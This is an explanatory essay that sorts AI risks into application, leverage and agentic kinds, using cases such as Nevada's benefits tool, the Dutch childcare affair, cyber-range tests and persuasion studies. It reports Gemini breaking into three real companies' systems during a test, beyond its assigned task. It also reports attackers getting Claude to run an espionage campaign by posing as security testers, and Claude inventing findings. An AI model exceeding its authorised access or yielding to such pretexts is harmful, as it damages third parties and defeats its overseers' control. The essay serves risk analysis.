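# Risks from AGI and superintelligence compared with risks from current AI applications

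## Three kinds of AI risk and the question of how to sort them

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in different ways. A system can make mistakes in the job an organisation gives it, help someone commit a crime or, if it can act by itself, take steps that nobody asked for. For at least a decade, researchers have argued over whether these dangers should be grouped together and how much attention should go to future machines that match or surpass people. The debate matters in practice because anyone who keeps a list of AI risks has to decide what to include and who monitors each risk.

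AI risks are hard to sort by type of system because different risks mostly come from the same type. Much of the present concern is about general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. A chess program is narrow AI. A public agency can use a general-purpose model to screen benefit claims, and a criminal can use the same model to attack a network. The model can also go beyond its assigned task when it runs as an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little or no human direction at each step. Google's technology comes close to providing a real example of all three.

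### One technology, three routes to harm

Nevada's employment agency is introducing a Google tool for appeals over unemployment benefits, as The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. After a state referee has heard both sides of an appeal, the tool reviews the evidence and documents, checks the relevant Nevada law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must sign before it takes effect. The contract requires the tool to reach decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and missed information in some documents, though the agency's director says both faults are fixed. The risk is that someone who qualifies for benefits will not get them.

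Attackers have also used Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (Infosecurity Magazine) describes government-backed groups that used AI in late 2025 to write code, gather information about targets and research publicly known software flaws. Google (2026) also saw attackers use AI to develop malware and for phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords). In May 2026 Google announced that it had, for the first time, caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about) that it believes AI helped to develop. Google did not link that exploit to Gemini in the announcement. These are a company's observations of who used AI and for what, and they do not show how much the attackers could have done without it.

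The agent case also dates from May 2026. Irregular, a security firm, was testing Gemini's cyber skills and asked it to retrieve information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. The model had internet access that it should not have had, and it guessed a password and got into the real company's service, as Hindustan Times reported in *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Web searches on the name also led it to public repositories containing other companies' login details, which it used to enter more systems, bringing the total to three companies. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, said the model had mistaken the sites for part of the test. Google also said the model stopped each time before doing further damage, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).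 Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the incident to human error in setting up the test. That seems fair but incomplete, since nobody at Irregular or Google told the model to guess a password.

The Nevada case is an example of **application risk**, which is the risk that comes from putting an AI system to a particular use, through its errors or through the use itself. One state senator objects that appellants never consent to having a Google system handle their cases. Her objection is to the use itself, so it would stand even if the system made no errors.

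The attackers are an example of **leverage risk**. AI leverage is the added power AI gives people to do what they already want to do, and leverage risk is the harm they do with it. These people may be thieves, or officials who want more control over a population.

Irregular's test is a small-scale example of the **risk from agentic general systems**, which are agents that can act across many domains. The harm comes from steps the system chooses without anyone ordering them.

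These kinds of risk differ in how the harm comes about. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers three questions for tracing this: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI does harm by failing at something people want or by succeeding at something they don't, and whether a person, an AI or some combination of the two acts. Chin wrote the questions for catastrophes on the scale of millions of deaths, but they also work for the smaller cases here, and the answers don't depend on which model was running. In Nevada, nobody means to deny benefits to people who qualify, and the main danger is that the tool fails. The attackers do mean harm, and the danger is that the model succeeds. In Irregular's test, nobody meant any harm, but the model succeeded and took the steps by itself.

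These questions can lead to different classifications of the same case. Suppose an outsider tricks a company's agent into handing over files. A person intends the harm, which points to leverage risk, but the agent takes the decisive step, which points to agentic risk. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which sets out a framework for governing AI agents, lists such external manipulation separately from an agent's own failure, but offers the distinction as an aid to finding risks rather than as a rigid taxonomy. Bengio and colleagues use three different categories: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Their malfunctions category includes both an unreliable chatbot and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

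### From hazard to risk

The vocabulary for all this comes largely from work on natural disasters and industrial safety. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a river that floods, a faulty system or a dangerous capability. Exposure means the people and property within its reach. Vulnerability covers whatever makes them easier to hurt. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) treats disaster risk as a function of all three, which one can write as

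risk = f(hazard, exposure, vulnerability).

A flood plain where nobody lives has a hazard but almost no risk. UNDRR's *Disaster risk information* (2017), part of the United Nations' agreed terminology, also lists capacity, the means people have to manage the danger.

In Irregular's test, the hazard was an agent with hacking skills and internet access, and the exposed parties were companies whose systems it could reach. Their vulnerability was a guessable password in one case and published login details in the others. (Computer security specialists use "vulnerability" more narrowly, to mean a flaw an attacker can exploit.) Chin counts a model's capabilities as hazards for much the same reason that a safety engineer counts a tank of fuel as one. Both are useful, and whether they do harm depends on what happens next.

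Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If the tool only just meets the 90 percent accuracy requirement in Nevada's contract, 1,000 appeals produce 100 faulty drafts. Suppose that referees catch 80 of them and 20 wrong rulings go out. If the referees come to trust the tool and catch only 40, 60 wrong rulings go out, three times as many, although the tool is as accurate as before. These catch rates are hypothetical, but Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told The Nevada Independent that human reviewers could place too much trust in the tool's decisions.

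Multiplication can give the same number for many small losses and one enormous loss, so disaster specialists use two further terms. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* uses "extensive risk" for the risk from frequent, low-severity events and "intensive risk" for the risk from rarer, high-severity events. Wrong benefit rulings are an extensive risk for the state as a whole, though the severity is high for a person who cannot pay the rent. An AI-assisted attack that shut down a national power grid would be an intensive risk.

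Tracking a risk means recording it, assigning someone to watch it, and updating its likelihood and severity. Organizations usually do this in a risk register, which lists each risk with its priority, owner and plan for reducing it. A working entry needs a description of the harm, an owner, an indicator that changes with the risk, and a date for the next review. For Nevada, the entry might read "eligible claimant loses benefits after a faulty AI draft", with the employment agency as owner and the share of drafts that referees overturn as one indicator. A falling share could mean a better tool or lazier referees, so the agency would have to recheck a sample of signed rulings to know which.

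Attackers' misuse of Gemini needs a different owner, perhaps Google's threat analysts or a national cyber agency, and indicators such as the number of attacks in which investigators find signs of AI help. For agents, a developer could count how many times per thousand test runs a model acts outside its assigned targets. A single register can list all of these risks, but one official could not monitor them all with one indicator.

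### Near-term and long-term

For years, people usually divided AI risks by time. "Near-term" issues included biased algorithms, loss of privacy and accidents with self-driving cars. "Long-term" issues centred on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all of it. Definitions of both terms vary.

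The philosopher Carina Prunkl and the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone went through the literature to see what writers meant by the two labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that they mix four things:

- **Capabilities:** whether the concern is with current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further in the future.
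- **Certainty:** whether people understand the issue fairly well or have to speculate.
- **Extremity:** whether the focus is on harms of every size or on especially large ones.

Authors often switched between criteria for sorting risks without noticing. In a 2017 career guide, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by timing, as those society was already grappling with. He defined long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, when AI is far more advanced. An issue can therefore meet both definitions or neither.

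The four dimensions are matters of degree, and they are not independent, because studying the largest possible harms usually requires more speculation. But they don't always line up. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise the possibility, without claiming to have shown it, that injustices perpetuated by current algorithmic systems could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. Such a case would not fit either label. Irregular's test is also hard to label, because it involved a fairly advanced agent but had small, immediate effects.

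| Dimension | Current systems that entrench inequality | Gemini's break-ins of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Ordinary and already in use | Advanced, able to act with little direction |
| Impacts | Begin now, may last for decades or longer | Immediate |
| Certainty | Present harms fairly clear, lasting ones speculative | Google has confirmed the main facts |
| Extremity | Possibly very large | Small, on Google's account |

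This confusion affected a 2016 debate about superhuman AI. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against treating it as an existential threat, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument Etzioni was attacking, had never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the two sides as disagreeing about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet, which a dispute about dates could not settle.

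The distinction between near-term and long-term risks also became a dispute between groups. When the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, over 30,000 people signed, and other researchers objected that it drew attention away from harms the industry was already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the labels misdescribe both sets of concerns. Bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, so "near term" is wrong for them, and problems of controlling AI may cause significant harm within a decade, so "long term" may be wrong too. Calling a colleague's concern short-term can also suggest that the colleague is short-sighted.

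Sorting risks by how they cause harm avoids some of this. Timing, certainty and scale remain separate facts to record about each risk, and a risk of any of the three kinds can be near or distant, certain or uncertain, large or small.

### Together or separately

Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, raised an early version of the sorting question in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Baum (2016) described one camp that wanted action on superintelligence now and another that thought the subject a distraction from existing AI, and argued that the same work could serve both. He proposed more technical research on safety, government policy, and a shift in the field's norms towards social benefit. His technical example was that machines can cause unwanted harm while pursuing another goal, as when a military drone kills civilians while hunting terrorists or a future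 stock-trading superintelligence attacks people.

Baum returned to the subject in 2018 in *In order to prepare for the impact of AI*, published by the World Economic Forum, where he compared AGI with asteroids. The US Congress had NASA track large asteroids although the odds of a collision were around one in 5,000 per century. Baum thought the odds of an AGI catastrophe over the coming century could be as high as one in a hundred, or even one in ten, which would make it 50 to 500 times as likely. His estimate is a judgement based on the pace of research and the strength of expert concern, so a reader who gives less weight to expert concern will arrive at a lower figure. The comparison is more useful for showing a difference in tracking, since astronomers can identify and count asteroids but there is no agreed way to tell when an AGI has arrived.

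Baum concluded that action mattered most, whether people considered narrow AI and AGI "together or separately". But anyone building a risk register has to decide whether application risk, leverage risk and the risk from agentic general systems should share one list, one set of owners and one severity scale, or whether each needs its own.

The other question is whether "AGI" or "superintelligence" can mark the point where one kind of risk begins. Baum's 2018 division put narrow AI, safely under human control, on one side and AGI on the other. One of the more general systems he could point to then was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had mastered three board games. Today's general-purpose models fit neither side well, because they do far more than play games but people disagree about whether any of them is AGI. Gemini got into three companies' systems while people were still disagreeing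 about this, so a register that added its entry on agents only once AGI arrived would have had nowhere to record the incident.

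## Risks from new applications of AI

A risk register entry for an application risk has to specify both the AI system and how an organisation uses it. The same language model can draft party invitations and rulings on unemployment benefits, but only the rulings can leave someone unable to pay rent. This harm can occur even if nobody intends it and the system does only its assigned task. The organisation can end the risk by stopping that use, even if the model stays on sale, which helps explain why the European Union's AI rules attach many duties to particular uses.

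### From a choice of use to a false accusation

A benefits agency that wants fewer wrong payments could use a model to find claimants who need help with the form or claimants who may be committing fraud. The data and the model might be almost the same for both uses, but a claimant flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary phone call in the first case and be investigated in the second.

Someone then has to decide what the system will predict. Agencies usually cannot observe what they care about, such as whether a claimant means to deceive them, so developers train the system on a recorded outcome instead, known as a proxy. The proxy may not match what the agency cares about, a problem that *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) calls "target misalignment". Critics of child-welfare screening tools, for example, have asked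 whether the tools simply flag families who have more contact with social services. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy tests compare predictions with the proxy, so a system can pass them while predicting the wrong thing.

Records also show only what happened after the decision an agency made. If an investigation led to services that helped a family, the file shows a good outcome, and a model trained on such files may rate similar families as safe to leave alone.

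Even with a good proxy, a system that looks for something rare will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of an agency's 1,000,000 claimants commit fraud. Its system detects 95 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claimants.

| | Claimants | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 59,000 | 941,000 |

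Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flags are right, or about 16 percent. In general,

share of flags that are right = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

where b is the base rate (the share of claimants who commit fraud), d is the detection rate and f is the share of honest people the system flags. Perfect detection would raise the 16 percent only to 17. Cutting f from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 49, because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1.

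The errors may also affect some people far more than others. Suppose 200,000 of the claimants, a fifth of the total, have irregular incomes, and the system wrongly flags 13 percent of the honest people in this group but only 3 percent of other honest claimants. If both groups have the same rate of fraud, the overall false-flag rate is still 5 percent, but people with irregular incomes receive 25,740 of the 49,500 false flags, more than half.

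The harm from a false flag depends on how much officials rely on it. A caseworker who treats the flag as a reason to review the file may clear the claimant in ten minutes. If the agency stops payments before investigating, 49,500 honest people go without money while they try to prove their innocence.

Scale makes this worse because a badly set threshold affects every claimant each time the system runs, whereas a harsh caseworker affects only one caseload. If the system ran monthly with a 5 percent false positive rate and independent errors, 46 percent of honest claimants would get at least one false flag within a year (1 − 0.95¹²). In practice, people's circumstances change slowly, so fewer people would get false flags, but those people would get them repeatedly.

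### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority ran a system of this kind every month from 2013 to 2019. About 583,000 households in the Netherlands receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare, according to the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Officials wrongly accused around 10,000 families of fraud and made them repay tens of thousands of euros, which led to unemployment, bankruptcy or divorce, according to Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021). The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), and a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021) help to separate what the model did from what people decided.

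Staff trained the model on thousands of claims that caseworkers had already found correct or incorrect. Before each month's payments, the model gave every new or changed claim a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. Caseworkers checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the score as measuring the risk of inaccuracy. That made it a poor proxy for fraud, since a confused parent and a dishonest one can enter the same incorrect information on a form.

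The model used several dozen indicators, including income, the distance from home to the childcare and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Lacking Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's score. As the model received more examples of correct claims from non-citizens, this indicator lost weight, and staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. Even so, non-citizens, lone parents and families with incomes under €20,000 were over-represented among the 1,000 highest scores. The ministry attributed part of this to poorer families receiving larger allowances, but conceded that it could not rule out bias. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the use of nationality discriminatory. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million.

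Caseworkers saw neither the score nor the reason for the check, so blind deference to the score was not the main problem. They compared the claim with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something looked wrong. If parents did not send them, or the office failed to register them properly, the allowance could be changed wrongly. Checks on new claims also delayed the first payment, sometimes by several months.

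The ruinous debts came largely from an "all or nothing" rule, under which a parent who had received €12,000 in childcare allowance and left €300 of their own share of the costs unpaid could owe the full €12,000. In 2009 the tax authority asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel a family's whole allowance in such cases. He called this strict reading of the law "arguable" but advised judging each case on its merits. The authority chose the strict reading anyway and later applied it to administrative errors such as a missing signature. The Council of State, the highest court in these cases, upheld the practice until October 2019.

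If officials also suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan, and the parent had to pay in 24 equal instalments, or €500 a month in this example. They often suspected it because the parent had been late in telling the authority that childcare had stopped.

Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents whose childcare provider was under suspicion, before checking individual families. They described a group as "80% wrong/20% correct" without figures to support the ratio. In one case they kept treating parents this way after investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the provider. The tax authority also had a financial reason to be strict, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup it every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits.

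None of these practices required a model. I would therefore attribute most of the severity to policy, and to the model only the choice of whose claims got the extra checks. Without the strict rule, a false flag would mostly have meant lost time and a delayed payment for a family. The rule and the group action would still have ruined families if there had been no model, though perhaps not all the same ones.

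The 2020 inquiry cannot establish how much the model contributed, because risk profiles that included nationality were outside its remit. A second inquiry examined those profiles. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), lists the misuse of data as one of several causes and also holds the cabinet, parliament and the courts responsible.

Automation contributed more to the harm in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and aimed to recover supposed welfare overpayments. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's income evenly over a period to estimate what they had earned in each part of it. Someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the next six could appear to have earned wages all year. The commission found that the method was neither accurate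 nor lawful. It also said that automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

### Harm from a system that works

Better accuracy would have helped many Dutch and Australian claimants, but it makes tools that produce sexual images of real people without their consent more harmful, because a more convincing image can do more damage. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that such abuse is well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Incident databases can show that cases occur, but a rising count may mean more abuse or just more reporting.

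Bengio and colleagues class these images as malicious use, which is right for a person who makes one to humiliate somebody. But the company that offers the tool has also chosen a use, and it can withdraw the tool or block the requests. A register could therefore give the company its own entry and use the share of test requests that its tool refuses as an indicator. Even rare abuse matters because at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If one in 100,000 of them made one such image a week, they would make 7,000 images a week in total.

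The 2026 edition of that report covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition included. A risk register copied from its list would cover these images but not the Dutch affair.

### Limited systems and nuclear decisions

Some harms from AI applications are small, such as a wrong benefits decision that hurts one household, but many of them can add up. A single application can also contribute to a catastrophe if the decision it informs is big enough. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) lists AI in military decision-making as one of five global catastrophic risks, alongside climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids.

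An AI system could lead to a mistaken missile launch without having goals or general intelligence. It might only classify sensor readings as a missile attack or not. If the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and the system never misses one but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Safety would then depend on people rejecting the false alarms, possibly within minutes. An officer who has come to trust the system may pass the warning on without an independent check, and a leader who believes it may launch before the supposed missiles land.

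Language models could also enter the process by drafting the assessments and options that leaders see. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 76 escalation scenarios. Each model advised a nuclear-armed state and had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2 percent of its answers, but chose to threaten it in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

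The models' answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on these prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

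*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examines time pressure and accidents using 21 simulated nuclear crises, with three AI models playing rival leaders. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75 percent of those with one, in which it was far more willing to escalate. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one and informed only the side that had chosen the original move. Such accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and the opponent could not tell them from deliberate attacks. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though some reduced the violence.

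Payne concludes that the taboo on nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, while Jensen and colleagues found that the models they tested almost always avoided nuclear use. The experiments' designs probably explain much of the difference. Payne's models played long contests for territory, with a winner at the end and a rival who could retaliate. Their instructions gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable. Jensen's models answered single questions. Neither experiment tested a narrow warning system or measured what human officials do with a model's advice.

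That gap matters for the main reply to this worry, which is that a person still makes the decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. Human control is a good reason not to read a model's 2 percent as the chance of a launch, but it is weaker as a guarantee, because a person can only reject a false alarm with enough time and some independent reason to doubt it. Dutch caseworkers reviewed every claim the model selected, but families still lost money they were entitled to.

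Nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe happening this way. But a defence ministry could track the risk by measuring how many minutes its staff have between an alarm and a decision, and what share of planted false alarms they reject in drills.

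## Risks from the power AI gives to people

With AI leverage, people still choose the aim, but AI changes who can achieve it, how fast and at what cost. Better AI can reduce the risk of mistakes in a defence ministry's warning system, but it also lets a thief do more harm.

Researchers try to measure the power AI gives people as uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the best tools available without it. A chatbot's answer may be alarming but provide little uplift if it repeats a textbook the person could have read.

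### Why risk can rise while attackers get worse

A simple model multiplies three quantities:

expected successful attacks a year = people able to try × attempts per person per year × chance of success.

The expected harm per year is the expected number of successful attacks per year multiplied by the average damage from each. Suppose only 1,000 experts could carry out some attack at first, and AI later enables 50,000 people to do it, most of them much less skilled.

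| | Experts only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to try | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Attempts per person per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 2% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The average attempt is now one-fifth as likely to succeed, but successful attacks go from one a century to one a decade. Police would see about five attempts a year, nearly all of them failures, and might correctly conclude that AI attracts incompetent attackers, even though the risk had risen tenfold. If the original experts still succeed 10 percent of the time, the newcomers succeed only 1.8 percent of the time but account for nine in ten successful attacks.

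The example assumes that newcomers are as willing to attack as the experts were, and that their successful attacks do as much damage. Newcomers might be more willing, since an expert who spent ten years learning a trade has a career to lose. If a newcomer's successful attack did only a tenth of the damage of an expert's, expected harm would nearly double instead of rising tenfold. AI can also help the experts try or succeed more often.

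### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

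Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. They calculate that, with so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

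The trial is good evidence that chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about current models, since the newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the end. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up, and did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project. Trained biologists might gain more than novices did, because they can more easily notice when a model is wrong.

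Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. The upper end of the trial's uncertainty interval is an effect that would more than double a novice's chance of completing a typical task, so the trial does not show that these developers were too cautious.

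### Attacks on simulated networks

Hacking needs no laboratory skills, and the evidence on it changed quickly in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reported that by May, a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

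Spending more on computing power can partly replace skill in these tests. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use improved its performance by roughly the same amount, with no plateau in the range tested.

"The Last Ones" was weakly defended, so AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate of only 78 percent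 would still succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs. AI could let more people attempt cyberattacks, and do so more often, because an attempt no longer takes a team of specialists.

The tests left out several things that protect real companies. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, although they still had no login details. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more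 secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

AISI did not measure uplift, because it did not compare human attackers working with and without the models. For a novice with no chance of breaking into such a network alone, nearly all of the model's success would count as uplift. An expert who could have broken in anyway might only save some time.

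Safeguards limit how many people can use this ability, but only as long as the best models can't be used without them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on AISI's cyber tests. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, although AISI cautions that this is not a basis for predicting whether open-weight models will match the leading models' more recent jumps in ability.

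### The 2025 espionage campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude agents to carry out most of a cyber espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The attackers persuaded Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts.

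Claude searched for weaknesses in targets that people had chosen and wrote code to exploit them. People approved the move from searching to breaking in, and decided whether to use stolen login details in sensitive systems and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

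If people supply only 10 to 20 percent of the effort, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The actual gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented findings, such as login details that did not work, and the attackers had to check its results.

These figures come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and outsiders cannot easily check them. According to CyberScoop, security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise (technical traces that let others recognise the same attacker) and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Without such traces, other organisations cannot tell whether the same campaign hit them, a problem raised in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Even if the techniques are old, risk rises in the model if AI lets more people use them or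 lets the same people use them more often.

The campaign is hard to classify because an agent took most of the steps but people wanted the result. It belongs under leverage risk, since the attackers supplied the aim and the targets and could have stopped at each approval. In Irregular's test of Gemini, by contrast, nobody had asked the model to enter three real companies' systems. If Claude had attacked an organisation that its operators had not chosen, that attack would count as a risk from agents acting beyond their instructions.

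A risk register should still record how much of the work the agent did, because this affects which safeguards can help. Police can arrest the operators and a developer can ban their accounts, but a defender facing several operations per second also needs automated detection. Classifying risks only by who typed the commands would put the campaign in the wrong category, and this mistake would become more common as agents issue more of the commands.

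They already seem to be doing so. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group breached one software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. So AI may also increase the damage from each successful attack, if it helps attackers use everything they reach.

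Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. A broader sample covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The high-risk users differed from the low-risk ones in how they organised the AI's work, rather than in technical skill. If that is right, estimates of the number of capable attackers will be too low if they are based on people's training or past experience. But the sample leaves out attackers who used other models or escaped Anthropic's notice, and the company cannot count them.

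### Persuasion

Political campaigns and fraudsters have to change what people believe or do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

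The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Human debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

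In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The result matters because people can say they agree with something without acting on it.

The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations.

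In the experiments, several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, out-persuaded skilled people in text conversations. This does not show that AI can swing an election, because the participants had joined a paid study and their political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most voters would give a campaign message. Outside a study, getting people's attention may be harder than persuading them.

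But a campaign could repeat the conversation shortly before a vote, when a short-lived effect is enough. Human canvassers would need about 233,000 working hours to hold a million 14-minute conversations. An AI can hold many at once, so the number of attempts depends on computing budget and access to voters.

### Power that needs fewer people

Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Organisations that can already pay for large campaigns might use it to replace their human persuaders. The companies that build the models could also gain power by deciding which positions their systems will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access. Neither would have to involve a crime. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists, so whether influence becomes more concentrated depends on who gets the best systems and who can reach an audience.

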